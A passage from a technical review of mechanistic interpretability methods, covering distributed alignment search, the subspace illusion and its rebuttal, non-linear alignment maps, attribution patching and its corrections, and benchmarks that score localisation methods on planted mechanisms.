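The translation turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between the network and the algorithm does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. Localisation requires a stricter version, constructive causal abstraction, which assigns each variable a separate set of coordinates.

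The researcher may also propose an algorithm that the model doesn't use. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use the carry in addition as a test variable in *MIB*, their benchmark of localisation methods, but warn that a model may add numbers without computing a carry.

### Distributed alignment search

Early work looked for variables in groups of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can fail in a network with two neurons. Its inputs *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "true" only if both are 1:

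first neuron = 0.94*a* − 0.34*b*

second neuron = 0.34*a* + 0.94*b*

output = first neuron + second neuron − 1.8, where a positive number means "true"

The base input has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and the source input has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. Changing *a* to 1 in the base should make the answer true. But swapping in the source's value for the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still false, because the weights have rotated the two inputs by 20° and both neurons now depend on *a*. Rotating the neurons' activations back by 20° makes the first coordinate exactly *a*. Swapping that coordinate and then rotating forward again gives 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, which is true.

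In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds one by training:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of coordinates *k* that the variable should occupy.
2. Run the base and the source, and multiply both activation vectors by a rotation matrix *R*.
3. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
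4. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with what the algorithm predicts for this swap.
5. Adjust *R* by gradient descent so that the two agree more often. The network's own weights don't change.

When *k* is 1, this amounts to finding a direction *v* of length one, and the swap is

new *h* = *h*(base) + [(*h*(source) − *h*(base)) · *v*] *v*

Standard DAS requires trying several values of *k* by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns *k* during training.

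Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that had learned to answer "true" when two pairs of objects both match or both don't, as in (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D). An obvious algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. In a layer of 16 neurons, DAS found coordinates for the two equality variables with an IIA of 100%, while a search through groups of neurons reached only 60%. By the third layer, DAS did no better than chance, at 50%. These scores were measured on the data used for training, so they may be somewhat too high.

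A perfect score didn't always mean that the network had computed the variable. Geiger and colleagues also studied a BERT model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found coordinates that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car", with an IIA of 100%. A second search then split these coordinates into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. BERT had apparently stored the two words separately, and a later layer had yet to compute how they were related. The same test did not find the first object's identity within the equality network's coordinates (51%), which suggests that this network had computed equality.

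Researchers still use DAS. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses it to study how models keep track of pronouns, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to study how Llama adds numbers.

### The subspace illusion

Swapping activations along a trained direction can change the answer even if the network never uses that direction to pass on the variable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda explain how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*.

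Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is −1 or 1 depending on the variable, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read the second, but it is 0 on every input. The layer therefore plays no part in passing on the variable. Let the base be (−1, 0) and the source (1, 0), and swap along the diagonal, *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between source and base is (2, 0), and its component along *v* has length 2/√2 = √2. Adding √2*v* to the base gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

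| Swapped part | New activation | Value that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

Activations differ along the diagonal between prompts because of the first coordinate, and changes along it affect the output because of the second. DAS optimizes for directions that change the output, so it is likely to select the diagonal. Patching along the diagonal produces the activation (0, 1), which is off-distribution.

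In GPT-2 small, each MLP block's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the block's output. If the residual stream contains a variable, the neurons' activations will usually vary with it along some of these directions. Changing the activations along other directions can add almost any vector to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find an illusory direction in nearly any MLP block between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it.

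Makelov and colleagues tested this on the Mary and John task. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small send the name movers a signal about which of the first two names to avoid. The researchers swapped activations between prompts that differed only in the order of those names, so transferring this signal should make the model predict the wrong name. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP block, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream just after it. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference, with the share of predictions that flipped in brackets. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

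| Swapped part | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8% (0%) | 124% (55%) |
| Trained direction | 47% (4%) | 141% (75%) |
| Trained direction, readable part only | 14% (0.2%) | 128% (63%) |
| Trained direction, unreadable part only | 0% (0%) | 14% (0.4%) |

Swapping activations along the trained direction in the MLP block removed almost half of the logit difference, although swapping the whole block slightly increased it. Most of the effect disappeared when the part of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero was removed. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect in a similar test. Later components together read every part of the residual stream, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries. The residual stream direction was also close to the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention,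 with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test prompts used new names, objects and sentence templates. The effect also appeared with 100 dimensions instead of one. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that DAS had discovered something the block learned in training.

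The same pattern appeared for facts in GPT-2 XL. Swapping activations along one direction in an MLP block could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but swapping the block's entire activation had a negligible effect, as did swapping only the part of the direction that can affect the block's output.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that tracks a real variable will often include a part that those layers ignore.

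Their example is a toy network that turns an input *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The third value carries the input, and swapping it from a run with *x* = 5 into one with *x* = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Keeping only the readable part of that direction changes (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the same swap then raises the output only to 1.8. The test would therefore reject a correct direction.

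However, the swap gives 1.8 only because the new vector is shorter than the old one. Makelov and colleagues rescale the new vector to length one, which makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues say rescaling would make the problem worse, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. The example doesn't validate the test either. This network has only one readable direction, so even the illusory direction passes after rescaling.

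Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. Intervening in the MLP block flipped only 4% of predictions, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can also fall sharply without changing the answer. It would fall by about 50% if the right name's probability dropped from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so shifting the logit difference by almost half is a lot for one of them. In the experiments on facts, they had trained each direction on a single pair of prompts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction need only mean "give this answer" and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

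Wu and colleagues then used DAS to trace the position signal. In the residual stream at the last token, IIA rose from 11% before layer 8 to 69% after it, and the output of that layer's attention heads scored 48%. No single head scored above 0%, and the two that Wang and colleagues had identified scored less than 20% together. The signal therefore seems to be spread across more heads than the original circuit suggested, although an all-or-nothing score like IIA can miss small contributions from single heads.

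Both groups conclude that the layer 8 MLP block carries little or no position information, but they disagree about whether a careful user of DAS would have been misled. The low IIA was a warning on the Mary and John task, but relying on such a warning would be risky because the directions for facts often did change the model's answer.

### Non-linear maps

A rotation is only one way to choose new coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible map, including ones that bend and fold the space of activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, one can align any network that solves a task with any algorithm that solves it too. Their theorem has five assumptions:

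- The number of possible inputs is finite or countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

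Roughly, the proof works because the map can carry out the algorithm itself. Each input produces a different activation, so a sufficiently complicated map can determine from the activation that the sum is 17 + 25, calculate the carry, and store it in its own coordinate. After someone swaps that coordinate, the reverse map can produce an activation that makes the network output 32. The IIA is therefore 100%, even if the network never calculated a carry.

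The theorem only guarantees that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one, using a reversible neural network. On the equality task, a linear map scored much lower in the third layer than in the first, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With the non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network represents equality. A non-linear map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

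The experiments also used the Mary and John task with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm had one variable, for whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse. The non-linear map reached 100% on untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, since an untrained model can't do the task, but the experiments show that the problem extends to them. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% throughout training. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability at the task.

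This favours linear maps, but they aren't completely reliable. Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself on the task, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task. Geiger and colleagues had also tested DAS on random networks. Its score stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input.

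Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps one allows. One response is to allow only linear maps, and a common argument for this is that later components can easily use linearly decodable information. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) adds the practical reason that a linear map lets one compare the size of an edit with the differences that occur naturally between prompts.

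Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear map only when there is reason to think the variable is represented linearly. Otherwise, the map's accuracy must be weighed against its complexity, and they know of no principled way to do so. Powerful probes raised the same problem. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that non-linear methods did substantially better, but their higher scores could reflect either a better description of the model or a map that performs more of the computation itself.

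Testing on new data is another safeguard because it can expose a map that has only memorised how to handle particular names. In one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the training and test prompts shared no names, and the non-linear map's IIA was low on the test prompts.

### When a direction counts as evidence

Neither safeguard rules out the subspace illusion, because the illusory direction in GPT-2 small was linear and had its effect on new names and sentences. A convincing case therefore needs separate checks on the map and on the direction.

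The prompts used to train and test the map should differ in their names, numbers and wording, and the map should score clearly higher than a swap that does nothing. The same search should fail on a copy of the model with random weights, and score lower for rival algorithms that give the same answers on ordinary prompts. Prompt pairs are most useful when the algorithms predict different results after a swap, as when only a carry produces 32. Even then, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) cautions that more than one algorithm may fit the same network.

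Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for the direction in the residual stream, since information at a token position can't bypass it. Inside an MLP block, one check is to remove the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores, rescale what remains and repeat the swap. Another is to swap the whole vector between prompts that differ only in the variable. If swapping the whole vector has no effect but swapping the direction alone has a large one, either the direction is illusory or the layer contains two signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is unlikely to be common, but they can't rule it out in a given case.

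The best evidence for a direction is that known components write to it and read from it. Makelov and colleagues' residual stream direction meets this standard, because the S-inhibition heads write to it and it closely matches what the name movers read. Researchers can also try to split the coordinates into the variable's inputs, as Geiger and colleagues did with BERT. If the split succeeds, that would mean the model hasn't yet computed the variable at that layer.

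A low IIA is harder to interpret. The model may not use the variable at all, or it may store it at another token, in more dimensions than the search allowed, or in a form that no rotation can isolate.

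## Estimating swap effects with gradients

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component tested. This is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but the number of passes grows with the number of components, token positions and prompts. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates the effect of patching each activation from one set of gradients.

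### A straight-line approximation

Let *M* be the measure of success, such as the logit difference. Let *a* be a component's clean activation, and let *δ* be the counterfactual activation minus the clean one. Taylor's theorem splits the effect of the swap into terms:

*M*(*a* + *δ*) − *M*(*a*) = gradient · *δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* + higher-order terms

The gradient is ∂*M*/∂*a* at the clean activation. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as *a* changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

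estimate = (counterfactual activation − clean activation) · ∂*M*/∂*a*

Three passes are enough to score every component. A forward pass on each of the two prompts gives the activations, and a backward pass from *M* gives the gradients.

The estimate is exact if *M* is linear in *a*, but can be far off otherwise. Suppose *M*(*a*) = *a*² and the swap moves *a* from 1 to 0. The true change is 0 − 1 = −1. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × (−1) = −2. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × (−1)² = +1, and adding it to the estimate gives the true change of −1. If the swap instead moves *a* from 0 to 1, the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0, although the true change is +1.

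Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with other shortcuts, such as patching random groups of components, on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the components with the largest effects using the least compute. They recommend it mainly for small components such as heads and neurons, because replacing a whole layer makes a bigger change, and the curvature that a gradient estimate ignores matters more.

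### What the refinements correct

Some components get estimates near zero even though patching them has a large effect. Kramár and colleagues trace many of these misses to saturated attention. Suppose a head's score for "Mary" is 5 higher than its score for "John" on the clean prompt and 5 lower on the counterfactual. The attention weight on "Mary" drops from 0.993 to 0.007. But at the clean prompt the weight changes by only 0.0066 per unit of score, so a linear estimate over the 10-unit change gives a drop of 0.07 instead of 0.99. Their method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly for each swapped query or key and uses the gradient only for later computation. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

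AtP\* also addresses cancellation between a neuron's direct and indirect effects. If a neuron adds 10 to the output directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, its total effect is 1. Overestimating the indirect part by 10% gives 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the neuron drops down the ranking. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. In Pythia-12B, this corrected the worst false negatives among the neurons. It helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, since they rarely cancel on all of them.

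Edge attribution patching applies the same estimate to connections, which makes it a fast approximation of path patching. It multiplies the change in a sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) combines it with integrated gradients to make EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts so that the estimate doesn't rely on a single point where the gradient may be zero. In the *a*² example, the average gradient between 1 and 0 is 1, so the estimate becomes −1, which matches the actual change.

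However, blending the prompts changes all the components together, so the scores also include interactions. Suppose *M* = *ab*, and both *a* and *b* fall from 1 to 0. Swapping either one alone changes *M* by −1, which plain attribution patching estimates correctly. Averaging the gradient along the joint path gives each a score of −0.5, because *a* and *b* shrink together. Neither score is the effect of swapping one component alone, but the two add up to the effect of swapping both, which may be what someone looking for a circuit wants.

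Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, hold the normalisation scale fixed and replace the slope of each neuron's activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. They compared estimates from both methods with the effects of real patching on 100 Mary and John prompts. The table gives the correlations, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

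| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models, and it takes no more passes. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small. But its correlations were lowest in Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, and a high correlation shows that the estimates rise and fall with the true effects, not that they are the right size. The ratio rule works best for swaps that bring an activation close to zero. For *a*² at *a* = 1, it gives a coefficient of 1, which is right for a swap from 1 to 0. For a swap from 1 to 0.5, the true change is −0.75, but RelP gives −0.5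 and attribution patching gives −1, so both are off by 0.25.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem with gradients. If a head splits its attention equally between two positions that hold the same information, lowering one attention score shifts weight to the other position and leaves the output unchanged. Both scores therefore have a gradient of zero, even though the head needs at least one of the positions. The paper's method, GIM, recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass. This spreads weight to positions with different information, which restores some of the gradient.

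GIM also holds the normalisation scale fixed and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. In GIM's example, an input of 3 becomes a query of 3 × 4 = 12 and a key of 3 × 5 = 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to 0 reduces the product by 180, but gradient times change estimates a reduction of 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360, because it counts the input once through the query and once through the key.

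GIM is designed to estimate the effect of changing several interacting components together. Activation patching on a single component would also miss the redundant attention scores, so a GIM score that differs from the patching effect isn't necessarily wrong.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied the second-order term and found that errors come mainly from how the rest of the network responds to a swap, rather than from the nonlinearity at the swapped component. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the final output was between 2 and 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, depending on the model, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

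The case for gradient estimates is weaker for neurons than for attention heads. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for swaps made before the activation function and 4.3% for swaps made after it. Swapping the same neuron at either point has the same true effect, so most of that gap must come from the activation function. The local correction also leaves out how strongly the neuron's output affects the final score, which may explain part of its failure. It is therefore better to take neurons' activations after the activation function. The remaining error then comes from later components, as it does for the outputs of heads.

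The second-order term doesn't require building *H*. A further backward pass, through the product of the gradient and *δ*, gives *Hδ* directly. Zhang and Wang use this to calculate a reliability score:

reliability score = |½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*| / |estimate|

A high score means that the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. In the *a*² example, the score is 1/2 = 0.5. On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had estimates that far off.

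Adding the second-order term to the estimate corrects it, but a single correction can overshoot when the swap is large. If *M*(*a*) = *a*⁵ and *a* moves from 1 to 0, the true change is −1. The first-order estimate is −5, and the second-order term is +10, so the corrected estimate is +5, which is further away and has the wrong sign. The multi-step correction divides the swap into *K* equal steps and recalculates both terms at each one:

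estimate = Σ over steps [gradient · (*δ*/*K*) + ½ (*δ*/*K*)ᵀ*H*(*δ*/*K*)]

With five steps, the estimate for *a*⁵ is −0.85. In theory, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/*K*².

Zhang and Wang tested this on models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five heads with the largest patching effects, they averaged the errors in the estimated effects and divided that average by the range of the true effects.

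| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Mary and John | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mary and John | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| GPT-2 small, later year | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
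| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |

In the "later year" task, the model must complete a date range such as "from the year 1742 to the year 17" with a later year. One step made the estimates worse for Pythia-410M, as with *a*⁵, because the swaps there were too large for a single correction.

The method worked well on most versions of the Mary and John task but helped little on facts. The counterfactuals also differed, since the fact prompts had their third token replaced with a random one rather than a plausible alternative. Smaller steps probably wouldn't help much. Integrated gradients applied to one head at a time should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but with ten points it left an error of 40.57% on Gemma's facts, almost the same as the five-step correction. It isn't clear what causes the remaining error.

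Errors of this size can change which heads a researcher finds. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small belongs to Wang and colleagues' circuit and ranks 7th of 144 by patching, with an effect of 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. One correction step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so a researcher using the 0.3 threshold would have known to check it. Attribution patching found 95% of the top 20 heads, and the corrected version found all of them.

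GIM did badly on this test, with an error of 54.71% for GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. Zhang and Wang attribute this to GIM's different purpose.

Correcting the estimate for one head at a time takes two backward passes per head, which is more work than the single forward pass that patches the head exactly. The correction saves compute only if one calculates it for all heads together, as Zhang and Wang also describe. But then each head's score includes its interactions with other heads. In the *ab* example, this would change the correct estimate of −1 to −0.5. The reliability score has the same problem when calculated for many components together, though this matters less if one uses the score only to choose what to patch.

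### Using a few exact patches

The alternative is to use the extra compute for real patching and correct the remaining estimates based on the errors it reveals. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt most errors have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of neurons and adds the median error to every estimate it hasn't checked. It uses the rest of its compute to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

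With 256 exact patches per layer in Gemma 2 9B, Guided-AP had 17% to 26% lower average error than using the same time to check only the largest estimates. It was also more accurate than the second-order corrections at the settings tested. The sample has to represent the whole layer. Taking the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead raised the average error in eight of nine settings.

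Reusing corrections from earlier prompts is riskier. It cut the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79% on factual prompts in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on the Mary and John task in one of those models. In the single-prompt tests, patching the neurons with the largest estimates already found nearly all of the top ten, so Guided-AP mainly improves the sizes of the remaining estimates rather than the selection of top neurons.

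### Estimates that run opposite to the effects

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports a more serious failure. McCann trained five two-layer transformers, each with about 104,000 parameters, to keep track of nested brackets. After training converged, McCann replaced each of ten components with its average output and compared the change in the model's loss with the gradient estimate. The correlations were −0.63, −0.22, −0.19, 0.11 and 0.59. In the three models with negative correlations, components with higher estimates tended to have smaller measured effects. In Pythia-70M, the correlation across the six layers was 0.05, and the estimates were 10 to 100 times too small.

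McCann's explanation is that training pushes the loss towards a minimum, where its gradient is small and mostly noise. The effect of a large change then depends on curvature, which the gradient estimate leaves out. Integrated gradients correlated with the measured effects at above 0.9995 in the small models and 0.98 in Pythia-70M. This agreement follows from the method's completeness property. With 32 points, the method takes far more compute than the ablation itself.

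McCann's finding probably doesn't extend to most patching experiments. McCann measured the effect of mean ablation on the loss, not the effect of swaps between two prompts, and the Pythia test covered only six whole layers and eight short passages. Training doesn't minimise the logit difference between two names, so there is no particular reason to expect the gradient of that difference to vanish. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tested Pythia-70M, using name swaps and the logit difference, and found that attribution patching correlated with the true effects at 0.98 for attention outputs, 0.73 for the residual stream and 0.51 for MLP outputs. McCann's finding is a good reason to check some of the estimates when estimating ablation effects on the loss of a fully trained model.

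### Variation between prompts and settings

An estimate can also be accurate for one prompt but not for the task as a whole. Zhang and Wang cite a 2026 analysis by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, who found that EAP-IG's results were unstable when the prompts or the method's settings changed. A circuit found in a single run may therefore depend on those choices as well as on the model.

The highest-scoring components vary more between prompts when the components are smaller. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran EAP-IG separately on each of 1,000 examples per task, for six tasks and five models, and kept the top 10% of components for each example. They then measured what share of these also appeared in at least half of the other examples' lists. The median was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks and 3.9% for individual neurons. With RelP, the figures were 78.4% and 4.5%.

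The low figures for neurons could mean that the model uses different neurons for different prompts, or that noise in the estimates reshuffles a very long ranking. Exact patching of the same neurons on several prompts would help tell which. Until someone has done that, a list of neurons from one prompt describes that prompt rather than the task. EAP-IG and RelP also disagree about which components matter, so consistent results from one method don't settle which ones do.

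### Estimate, flag, patch

An estimate that is too high does little harm, because patching will expose it. The costly mistake is a component whose estimate is too low to make the short list. A procedure adapted from Kramár and colleagues and from Zhang and Wang guards against both:

1. Estimate the effect of every head and neuron with attribution patching. Use neurons' activations after the activation function, and recalculate the attention weights for swapped queries and keys. For whole layers, patch directly, since there are few of them.
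2. Rank the components by the absolute size of their estimates. If there are several prompts, take absolute values before averaging, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel.
3. Flag the estimates with high reliability scores. On GPT-2 small, correcting only components above 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting all of them, at 28% of the cost. A threshold of 0.3 saved more compute but left most of the error in place in three other models. When the estimate is close to zero, look at the second-order term itself, because the ratio means little.
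4. Patch the components with the largest estimates and those with flags, and use the measured effects from then on.
5. Patch random groups of the remaining components. Comparing the groups that contain a given component with those that don't gives an upper bound on any effect the estimates missed. The bound assumes that effects roughly add up, so components with backups can still escape.
6. Repeat the search on new prompts and with different settings, and drop any component that doesn't recur from claims about the task as a whole.

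## Benchmarks that score localisation methods

One way to score a localisation method is to plant a mechanism in a network and check whether the method finds it. The correct answer is then known, but the network may not resemble a naturally trained one. The other way is to take an ordinary model and check how well the method's answer predicts the effects of interventions. Someone has to choose the intervention, though, and that choice may favour some methods over others.

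### Systems with a known design

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip whose design is fully known. They simulated every transistor while the chip ran three video games, then removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were needed for only one game, such as Donkey Kong, so a neuroscientist might have called them "Donkey Kong transistors". But a transistor does something much simpler, such as part of an addition, that one game needed and the others didn't.

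Recording activity was misleading too, because some transistors' activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn although they had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording had no numerical score, and judged the results against what engineers know about the chip. The removal experiments correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but it would have been a mistake to infer a transistor's function from the game that failed without it.

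For transformers, the closest equivalent is a compiled model. The tool Tracr turns a short program into transformer weights, so the mechanism is known exactly. However, most of the weights and activations in these models are zero, and none of their features are in superposition, so a method could do well on them and still fail on a trained model.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to carry out known programs. Their collection has 86 small models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the Mary and John circuit. Training assigns each step of the program to a component and has three goals:

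- The model gives the right output when nobody intervenes.
- Swapping a component that has a step assigned to it changes the output exactly as swapping that step changes the program's output.
- Swapping any other component leaves the output unchanged.

The third goal is new. To see why it matters, suppose the program computes 3*x* + 2, and one component outputs 3*x* + 2 while two spare components add *x* and −*x*. The spare components cancel, so the model meets the first two goals, but swapping either one alone changes the answer. Models trained without the third goal did have spare components that affected the output.

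Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 of the models and scored each by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. ACDC and EAP-IG scored highest, with no statistically significant difference between them. ACDC patches connections one after another and leaves out those that make little difference. EAP-IG is the version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over blends of two prompts. Plain edge attribution patching did poorly, possibly because the models had been trained until their gradients were tiny.

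ACDC also clearly beat (*p* ≈ 0.0004) subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components. Earlier comparisons, which mostly used circuits found by hand, hadn't shown a clear difference between the two methods. This is a good reason to test on models with a known circuit built in, although each of these models performs only one simple task.

### Memorised text in known weights

Researchers can also plant information in an existing language model. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they made a fresh copy of the model, chose 1% or 0.1% of its MLP neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorised the sentence. A localisation method then had to identify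 the trained neurons.

All five methods did far better than guessing. The two best, Hard Concrete and Slimming, came from research on shrinking networks and learn a mask over many neurons at once. When 0.1% of neurons held the sentence and Hard Concrete selected 0.5% of all neurons, it found more than 80% of the neurons that held it in three of the four models, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

Chang and colleagues also ran the second kind of test, on text that the models had memorised during ordinary training. They switched off the neurons each method selected and measured how much of the text the model could still reproduce. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after switching off 0.5% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. With a good method, accuracy falls on the target text but not on other memorised texts.

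| Method | How it scores neurons | Target text | Other memorised texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | Learned mask | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Slimming | Learned mask | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| Zero-Out | Ablating one neuron at a time | 46.1 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | Attribution | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Activations | Observation | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| Random | None | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Taking all the models together, the two tests ranked the methods in much the same order. No method isolated a single text, though. Switching off the neurons for one postal address also damaged the model's recall of other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible overlapped in a similar way. The methods may have been imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts. The second test can't distinguish these explanations because nobody knows which neurons the model actually uses for each text.

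The planted answer is also less certain than it looks because, although training changed only the chosen neurons, the model still needs its other components to produce the sentence. A method that identifies one of those components gets no credit, even if the model depends on it. The test therefore measures how well a method finds what training changed, which is narrower than finding everything the model uses.

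The latest work of this kind concerns unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted the personal details of invented people in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided 1,200 people into six groups and let the text about each group update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Ordinary text mixed into the same training updated all the weights, so the models kept their general abilities. Chang and colleagues had trained on the new sentence alone and had chosen whole neurons rather than individual weights.

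Leading unlearning methods stopped the models from revealing the details, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple gradient-based method that was given the true location erased the details well and resisted the attacks. This seems to conflict with Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing is no guide to which layer to edit, but the two results could both hold if knowing the location helps and tracing doesn't find it. Erasing a fact may also depend on location more than overwriting it does. It isn't clear how far the result applies to natural knowledge, since nothing in ordinary training would confine a person's details to a random scatter of weights.

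### How MIB scores a circuit

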